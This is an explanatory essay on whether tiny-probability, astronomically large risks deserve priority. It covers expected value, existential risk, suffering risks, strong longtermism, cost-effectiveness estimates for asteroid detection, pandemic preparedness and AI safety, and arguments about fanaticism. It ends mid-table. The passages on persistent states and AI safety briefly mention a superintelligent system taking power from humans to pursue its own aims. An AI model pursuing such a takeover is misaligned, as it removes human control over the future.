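# Should rare but cosmically large risks come first? Expected value, impartiality and neglectedness

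## The argument and its terms

Moral philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how much weight to give to catastrophes that would decide the fate of an enormous number of future lives, when those catastrophes are very unlikely or any one effort can barely affect them. The disagreement matters to anyone choosing where to give money or what work to do. A donor, for example, might have to choose between paying for treatment that will certainly save one life and giving the same sum to a search for large asteroids on course for the Earth, which would very slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe affecting all future generations. Her gift to the search will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but if it does, everyone born afterwards will owe their existence to it.

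Some philosophers, many of them close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources), hold that the donor should choose the asteroid search or similar work. Their argument has two versions, one about human extinction and one about suffering on an astronomical scale, and both use the same few terms.

### Terms

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. No single ticket pays £3, but someone who bought a very large number of them would win roughly £3 per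 ticket. Someone who goes by expected value alone will pay up to £3 for a ticket.

The donor's case has the same form, except that her money changes a probability and the prize is lives. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a future worth V lives, and her gift lowers the probability of that catastrophe by d. The expected value of the gift is then d × V lives. If d is one in a million, the gift is worth as much as saving one life when V is one million, and more when V is larger.

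We cannot get the probability of an existential catastrophe directly from the record of past extinctions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes probability to mean roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave is empty.

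The same paper defines an existential risk as a threat to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. The term therefore covers more than extinction. Humanity might survive but never reach or regain advanced technology. It might reach that stage in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it with good prospects and then permanently ruin them. "Humanity" here includes whatever our descendants become, so evolving into another species need not be a catastrophe.

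An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, where "significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can influence. Althaus and Gloor objected that the idea of existential risk groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that only end humanity. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only about one in ten billion individuals would be unhappy, so humanity would keep nearly all of its potential and the event would not be an existential catastrophe. It would still be an s-risk because the number of suffering beings is astronomical. A painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not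 an s-risk. Some events would be both, such as the permanent rule of a regime that wasted humanity's prospects and tormented its subjects.

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and whenever they live. It rules out counting a person's pain for less only because the person will feel it in the year 3000. The argument usually also needs a claim about beings who may never exist. In Bostrom's simplified version, the value of a life of a given length and quality depends neither on when it occurs nor on whether the person already exists. One can agree that timing doesn't matter but reject the claim about existence, by caring about everyone who will ever live while seeing no loss in a happy life that never begins.

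Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state it more exactly as two claims about the most important decisions facing people now. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly late date, say a hundred years from the decision. The decisions they have in mind are those of a society or an individual spending money on any cause they like, and of a person choosing a career. They judge the options by the information available at the time of choice, not by how things turn out. The thesis is purely comparative, so the near-term benefits may be large as long as the far-future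 ones are many times larger.

Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem. People use it as a guide to how much an extra unit of resources would achieve, on the assumption that those who work on a problem first take the best opportunities and leave worse ones for those who come later. According to Greaves and colleagues, many people already work on the next few years, while few work on the distant future.

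### The premises and the conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The stakes are vast: the catastrophes in question would destroy or ruin an enormous future, or fill it with an enormous amount of suffering.
2. The worth of an option is its expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny.
3. Some things that people can do now would lastingly shift the probability of these catastrophes, and people can estimate the size of the shift.
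4. Future and unborn beings count equally with those alive today.
5. Few people work on these risks, so extra effort achieves much.

Therefore, someone who wants to do as much good as possible should put the next unit of money or work into reducing these risks rather than into surer, more immediate benefits.

In the product d × V, the premises about the size of the possible future and the equal standing of the beings in it together imply that V is large. The claim about influence implies that d is greater than zero, and neglectedness is the reason to expect that d is not too small for each dollar or hour. The expected value principle allows the donor to multiply d by V and act on the result in the same way whether d is one in ten or one in a billion. In the version about suffering, V is the suffering that the catastrophe would cause, and the rest of the reasoning is the same.

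Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, breaks the reasoning about V into smaller assumptions. Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as a thousand years each, and assumes that a period in which people live good lives goes better than one in which nothing of value happens. Beckstead also assumes that what each period adds to the value of history as a whole mostly doesn't depend on what happens in other periods, and doesn't depend on when the period falls. The last assumption is that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. If these assumptions hold, the value of a future that is about equally good throughout is roughly proportional to its length, so the same chance of a future a thousand times longer is worth about a thousand times as much.

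The word "lastingly" in the premise about influence needs explaining, since the effects of most actions seem to fade or scatter over time. Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball that the wind blows about a putting green. The ball keeps moving while it is on the turf, but if it drops into the hole it stays there. They call a condition like the ball's being in the hole a persistent state, meaning one that tends to last a very long time once it comes about. Human extinction is the clearest example, because the chance that humanity would evolve again is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill's other main example is a civilisation controlled by an artificial superintelligence, which could copy itself indefinitely and keep the same goals for as long as civilisation lasts. If the world has not yet settled into such a state, and people can make a good one more likely or a bad one less likely, their actions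 now have effects that last as long as the state does.

The conclusion applies to the next unit of resources, not to how society should divide its whole budget. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term work, and claim only that the world now spends far less on such work than it should. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not the more expansive view some people associate with the name.

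Claiming that one option does more good is also different from claiming that somebody ought to choose it. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper separates the axiological version of strong longtermism, about the value of our actions, from the deontic version, about what we should do. To get from the axiological version to the deontic one, Greaves and MacAskill add the principle that when some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, the agent should perform one of them. Greaves and colleagues defend a similar principle with two cases at a shallow pond. If a child asks you to wade in for her football, you may reasonably decline and keep your clothes dry, even if her pleasure would outweigh your annoyance. If she is drowning, you must go in, because the stakes are high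 and the sacrifice is small. They think the choice between long-term and short-term work is more like the drowning case.

### A short history

The mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the best-known early argument from a small chance of an immense good. In the *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670, he argued that a person unsure whether God exists should wager that he does, since the believer stakes something finite for a chance at an infinite reward. The modern argument relies on the same idea, that a large enough reward can make up for a low probability, but it does not require the reward to be infinite.

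The concern for future people has a separate source in the utilitarian tradition. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) favoured a utilitarianism that counts the happiness of every being capable of pleasure and pain. He wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. He also reasoned that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, and that the only difference is our greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect future people. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey took the same position about time in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save.

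Derek Parfit connected this concern to the danger of extinction at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing everyone would also prevent all future human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

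In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and named a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A year later he argued that total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. He defended maxipok in a 2013 paper. In the same year Beckstead completed a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University that set out the case in numbered steps and defended it from a broader set of assumptions than total utilitarianism. Beckstead claimed that the thesis could well be true and deserved more credence than most thoughtful people gave it, but did not claim great confidence in it.

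Writers whose first concern was suffering drew a different conclusion from the same large numbers. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets or by running vast simulations of minds that feel pain. Tomasik put the probability of an increase at about 70%, and advised people to prioritize making any spacefaring future more humane over ensuring that one happens. Althaus and Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk", argued in 2016 that reducing such risks is a neglected priority for many value systems, including some in which happiness also matters.

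The name "strong longtermism" dates from the end of that decade. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) originally claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations", the best option at the time of choice is one with the best effects on the very long-run future. The 2021 version limits the thesis to the most important decisions and adds that the far-future benefits must be much larger than the near-future ones. The paper is now the first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), whose contributors include both critics and supporters, with economists, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists among them.

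In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much one should give up for a tiny chance of an astronomically large gain, a question raised by Pascal's wager. Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that in realistic circumstances any view that meets a minimal standard of rationality must very often rank options by expected value.

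## The expected-value calculation, with numbers

Comparing the donor's two options requires estimates of d, the change in the probability of a catastrophe, and V, the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill make these estimates for four ways of spending money and compare each with a strong near-term alternative.

### The benchmark and the benefit ratio

The near-term alternative is giving out insecticide-treated bednets in places with malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life this way costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. Greaves and MacAskill use this figure as a rough upper limit on the near-term good that $100 can do. They admit that a more speculative project might do more good, and they leave aside work on factory farming because it is hard to compare benefits across species. They think the argument would hold even if the true figure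 were considerably higher.

They need to show that the decision has a property they call the benefit ratio, which means that the largest far-future benefit anyone could expect to achieve, without net harm in the near future, is many times the largest expected near-future benefit. In an appendix they prove that whenever this holds, every option close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The other half of strong longtermism, that every such option is also close to the best for the far future, follows if we first exclude options that do net expected harm in the near future. To establish the benefit ratio, they need only one way of spending $100 whose far-future benefit is many times larger than 0.025 lives, even if there are better ones.

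The calculation equates an outcome's value with the total well-being in it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that they could relax this assumption. They are less flexible about setting pure time preference at zero, because even a modest positive rate would defeat the argument.

### How many lives the future might hold

The figures for V come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). For the smallest, Newberry assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, with 11 billion lives in each. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

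Some evidence supports the figure of a million years. Mammalian species typically last between one and ten million years, and hominin species just under one million. The age of our own species also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. This evidence leaves out the danger that people will destroy themselves and the chance that technology will protect them. Newberry argues that leaving out both makes the estimate too low, if anything, because self-destruction can at most take away the million years, while better protection could add hundreds of millions.

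The larger scenarios have less to go on, since no species has ever settled another planet. For the Solar System, Newberry supposes that humanity lasts somewhere between one million and five billion years, treats every length in that range as equally likely, and takes the average of 2.5 billion. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. If energy is what limits population, the Solar System could support about 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹) lives a century, which over 25 million centuries makes roughly 10²⁷. In each scenario people fill the available space to its capacity. Greaves and MacAskill use these figures for the number of future lives, where "digital life" means conscious minds that run on computers:

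| Extent of civilisation | Without digital life | With digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its probability. The largest scenario with any real probability nearly always accounts for most of the total. If you give a credence of only 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way, that scenario alone contributes 0.0001 × 10³⁶, or 10³², to the expected number. Putting all your remaining credence on an Earthbound future adds only about 10¹⁴ more, which changes the total by about one part in a billion billion. Pessimism also has little effect, since a 50% chance that humanity dies out tomorrow only halves the expected number.

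Greaves and MacAskill believe any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, and they use that as their main estimate. It is cautious by the standard of the table, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Solar System with biological people is enough to reach it. Newberry's central estimate is 10³⁰. Because some readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on small credences in speculative scenarios, Greaves and MacAskill repeat the calculation with two lower figures. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System scenario and none in anything larger. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is for someone certain that humanity will never settle space and that digital minds will never exist. They think such certainty is overconfident, given that there is no known scientific obstacle to either. They ask whether you would be as surprised to learn that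 civilisation had spread across many solar systems as you would be to win the lottery.

### Why the effects might last

A large V is irrelevant if nothing that people do now can be expected to affect it. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast over time that the near-term difference usually makes up most of the total. They accept that this is true of some decisions. The hypothesis is about expected differences, not actual ones. Even a shopping trip may change who is born centuries from now, but since nobody can tell whether the change will be for better or worse, it plausibly adds nothing to the expected value of going.

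They answer that the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states, like the golf ball dropping into the hole. An action that makes a better state more likely has an expected effect that does not fade while the state lasts.

Extinction clearly fits this description, but survival fits it more loosely. Humanity is already surviving, so people can only change the chance that it goes extinct early, and the benefit lasts only as long as humanity then survives.

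Their other main example, a civilisation controlled by an artificial superintelligence, comes in two forms. In one, a superintelligent system takes power from humans to pursue its own aims. In the other, an authoritarian country builds such a system first and uses it to dominate the world, and its leader eventually hands control to a successor system with the same ideology. Either regime could last as long as civilisation does, and might settle space and create enormous populations. Preventing these regimes would make future lives better rather than more numerous, so the same calculation could apply to someone concerned mainly with future suffering.

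Extinction may not be the only catastrophe with permanent effects on population. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a summary of their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, compare extinction with a catastrophe that kills 10% of the people alive. If the population later recovers, the smaller catastrophe reduces the number of future lives by less than 10%, so preventing extinction does more long-run good for each present life at stake. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, preventing either catastrophe does the same long-run good for each present life at stake. Of the three population models Alexandrie and Eden examined, only the Malthusian one clearly implied a recovery after a pandemic that killed people but left buildings and machines standing. None implied a recovery after a disaster that destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. If these models are right, the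 long-run argument supports preventing large catastrophes in general, with no special priority for extinction.

### The four cases

The Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, has the best-documented figures. Greaves and MacAskill take most of their inputs from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*. Before the survey, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across would strike within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth, through attempts to deflect the asteroid or to prepare shelters and food. The survey therefore lowered the risk of extinction by

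1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 in 3 billion. It had cost $71 million by 2012, which is 710,000 lots of $100, so each $100 lowered the risk by about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplied by 10²⁴ future lives, this comes to roughly 500 million lives per $100. With 10¹⁸ it comes to 500 lives, and with 10¹⁴ to 0.05.

The table gives the results for all four cases, with the number of lives rounded as in the original. The last column shows the number of future lives at which $100 spent on reducing the risk does as much good as $100 spent on bednets, calculated by dividing 0.025 by the reduction in risk.

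| Use of $100 | Reduction in risk | Lives if V = 10²⁴ | Lives if V = 10¹⁸ | Lives if V = 10¹⁴ | V needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Further asteroid detection | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
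| Bednets | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

Further asteroid detection does much worse than the original survey because that survey found nearly all the large asteroids. The remaining chance of a large impact this century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest might cost $1.2 billion. Using the same 1% and 5% as before, Thornley calculates that this would cut extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion.

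For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill draw on *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The paper estimates the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century in three ways, with results between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill average the results of the two methods that gave lower estimates to get 1 in 22,000. They also adopt the paper's assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of the risk.

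They assume that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would then lower the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

On the main and low estimates, all four save more lives per dollar than bednets, though on the low estimate further asteroid detection saves only 12 times as many. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, further detection saves about 900 times fewer lives per dollar than bednets, and pandemic preparedness saves slightly fewer. The Spaceguard Survey saves twice as many, which is not "many times greater", and that money is already spent. So on this estimate, the claim that the benefit ratio still holds depends entirely on AI safety. Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end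 estimate in the literature. With that figure, pandemic preparedness saves about two lives per $100, far more than bednets, while further asteroid detection still saves fewer.

On the same assumptions, one person's $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill think it is roughly correct to scale the estimate down like this, because most of the organisations they mention accept gifts of any size and because returns probably diminish as spending grows.

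### Which numbers are evidence

Asteroid detection is the case with the best evidence for its inputs. The record of past impacts gives the probability of a collision, and the survey's budget is public. Even here, two of the four inputs are guesses. Newberry calls the 5% a "place-holder" and says the evidence for any precise figure is poor. There is no scientific consensus that even a 10 km asteroid could wipe out humanity, so the 1% is an assumption too. The cost is also open to dispute. Newberry mentions the figure of around $70 million but puts the total to date at about $600 million, which raises the cost per life saved to $18,000 on the restricted estimate and makes the survey less cost-effective than bednets.

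In the pandemic case, the probability is uncertain by a factor of more than ten thousand. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest estimates because Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves note that it has important flaws. With that method, pandemic preparedness would save between 0.2 and 8 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, well above the benchmark. The $250 billion spending figure is also cautious, because it is at the extreme upper end of the expected costs and would pay for general improvements to health systems rather than measures chosen to prevent extinction.

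AI safety does best in the table but has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They rely on surveys, including one of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5%, and they use 0.1% to be conservative. They give no data for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes.

The case for AI safety has a lot of room for error. A billion dollars' worth of bednets saves about 250,000 lives, so on the restricted estimate, a billion spent on AI safety needs to lower the risk by only 1 in 400 million to do as well. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of inputs that would make the case fail: 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that chance. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination unreasonable,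 though they grant that this is contentious.

They also have a reply for someone who doubts all four cases. Society could fund research into which efforts would help the far future, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To reject the benefit ratio because nothing can be done, you would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile opportunity will ever exist and that no research could find one. The reply is strongest against someone who thinks we don't yet know what to do, and weaker against someone who thinks the effects of any such effort will fade or that we will never be able to predict them.

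### Whether the argument needs such a large future

All these figures depend on lives that may begin thousands or millions of years from now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

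They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risks over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill more than half of them. An American's chance of dying in one in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

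Shulman and Thornley then propose measures that include vaccine development, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation values saving one life at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth their cost to the present generation alone.

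Those inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over 5 times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

The weakest assumption is the size of the cut in risk, which they support only by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. With the cautious inputs, the measures break even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, not far below the assumed 0.1. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the measures would have to remove about a third of all the risk in the decade to break even. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such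 pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The proposed measures cost less than that. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, so the case for the measures doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

Shulman and Thornley see a practical advantage in leaving the far future out, because they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If a government accepted even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save a million lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that would justify spending $7 trillion. A government that reasoned like this would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it.

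They do think a longtermist government would go further than cost-benefit analysis in some ways. It would pay for measures too expensive to pass the ordinary test. It would also move some money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing risks from AI and pandemics, because Ord thinks a nuclear war is fairly likely but very unlikely to permanently end humanity's prospects. Finally, it would fund what they call pure longtermist goods, which help people alive today very little but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

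They think all this would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. They suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to want refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

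Preventing catastrophes must save lives at a much lower cost to justify a private donor's money than a government agency's. The agency will pay $7 million or more to save a life, while the donor can save one with bednets for about $4,000. Spending $400 billion to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. If the same spending lowered the risk by 0.5 points, the cost would be up to $16,000 each. A donor who cares equally about everyone now alive, and not at all about future people, should therefore choose bednets over the whole set of measures, unless the catastrophes would kill far more than five billion people or the measures work much better than Shulman and Thornley expect.

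AI safety could be an exception. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, spending on it matches bednets in expected lives saved when 25 billion lives are at stake, about three times the present population. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the range they attribute to experts, the threshold falls to 2.5 billion. The donor could then prefer AI safety without counting any future lives, provided that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive and that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

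## Whether large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability

On the figures above, a $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 10 billion, and it does more expected good than bednets only because so many lives are at stake. The expected value rule sets no lower limit on the probability, so even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh a certain one. Some philosophers think this result shows that the rule is wrong, at least for extreme odds. Others think every way of avoiding the result is worse.

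Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates the problem with a case called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will spend it on bednets, and you are certain that this will save one person from dying of malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful human minds forever. Suppose there is a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that your gift to the research will make the difference and bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence (10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). That gift has the greater expected value, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and someone the bednets would have saved will die.

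A finite number of lives is enough to give the research the greater expected value. At the same odds, success would have to create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or more than 10¹⁰⁹ if the bednets would save a billion people instead of one.

### The thesis

Fanaticism in its positive form is the claim that, for any probability p above zero and any finite good v, some finite good V is large enough that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. The negative form is the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite loss, some larger finite loss is bad enough that suffering the smaller loss for certain is better than running that risk of the larger one. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, thinks it natural, though not inevitable, for the two forms to go together. Tarsney suspects that many people will find the negative form easier to accept. The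 negative form implies, for example, that a thousand years of poverty for certain is better than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ risk of a large enough amount of suffering.

Neither form specifies how large the stakes must be. Both cover only finite outcomes, so they don't depend on the infinite reward in Pascal's wager.

Expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because however small the probability p is, some V is large enough that p times V exceeds a guaranteed v. Value has no upper limit on the total view, since each additional happy life adds the same amount. Wilkinson points out that many rival views also allow unlimited value, including the view that average well-being is what matters, because a life could in principle be blissful for any length of time.

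Expected utility theory is more permissive. It requires only that a person maximise the expectation of some utility function, and utility may rise more slowly than value. But ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, a one-in-10-billion chance must be a chance to save more than 10²⁰ lives, instead of 10¹⁰, to beat saving one person for certain. A large enough prize still exists. To avoid fanaticism, utility must have an upper limit. Suppose saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving one life then has a utility of about one in a million, and no number of lives has a utility as high as 1, so no gamble with less than about a one-in-a-million chance of success can beat saving one life for certain.

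A good argument against fanaticism is also a good argument against always going by expected value when value is unlimited, but it does not by itself count against asteroid detection or AI safety. Someone can hold that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is too small to matter, whatever the stakes, and still act on a chance of 1 in 10 billion.

### Small steps to long odds

The spectrum argument for fanaticism, which Wilkinson credits to Beckstead, does not rely on expected value. It starts with an option that saves one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten lives looks better or, if ten is too few, a thousand or a million. A second trade reduces the chance by another hundredth, to 98.01%, in return for saving vastly more lives. After n trades of this kind the chance is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half after 69 trades, below one in a million after about 1,375, and below one in ten billion after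 about 2,300. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the certain rescue, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

The argument has two premises. The first is that cutting your chance of winning to some fixed fraction of what it was, such as 99%, is always worth it if the prize grows enough. The fraction has to be the same every time, because a series of smaller and smaller cuts might never bring the chance close to zero. The second is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

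Beckstead and Thomas conclude in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid one permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells their example of a woman with a year left to live. The devil offers her a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. He then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in her chance. After ten trades she has a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000 trades her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

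To stop this, she must at some point refuse a trade no matter how many years the devil adds. With the utility function above, that point comes early, because a prize of a billion lives already has a utility of 0.999. No larger prize can make up for losing a hundredth of the chance of winning it. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this easier to believe than fanaticism. The spectrum argument therefore shows that both sides must accept something strange, but not which side is right.

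Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 100 people for certain. If such a chance is sometimes better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the lives on both sides of that comparison by 100 changes the verdict, even though the proportions are the same. If it is never better than any sure benefit, however small, then curing one headache for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody. There must then also be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that a chance of saving any number of people at the lower probability is no better than a chance of curing a headache at the higher one. Opponents who put an upper limit on utility can accept the change of verdict, because they hold that the hundredth life adds less utility than the first. Wilkinson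 objects that on the total view every life adds the same value, however many there are.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's other arguments adapt an objection that Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised in the 1980s against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether a couple would improve the world by having a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since even a happy child might lower the average.

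Some ways of avoiding fanaticism have a similar consequence. An impartial person might apply the utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) to the number of good lives in all of history. If there have been no good lives so far, a one-in-100-million chance of saving any number of people is worse than saving one person for certain. If a billion people lived well in ancient times, the same chance is better, provided it would save enough people. This is because one more life then adds only about a billionth of the utility still to be gained, rather than a millionth. The choice therefore depends on how many people lived well in the past, which nothing you do can affect. This violates what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options cannot change which is better.

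Accepting Background Independence does not get the opponent out of trouble, because people are uncertain about the past. To show this, Wilkinson uses stochastic dominance, a principle that most critics of expected value also accept. One option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Kosonen explains the idea with a simplified case about a distant planet, to which I have given small numbers in the table below:

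| Number of happy lives | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet, whatever you do | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Risky option plus planet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

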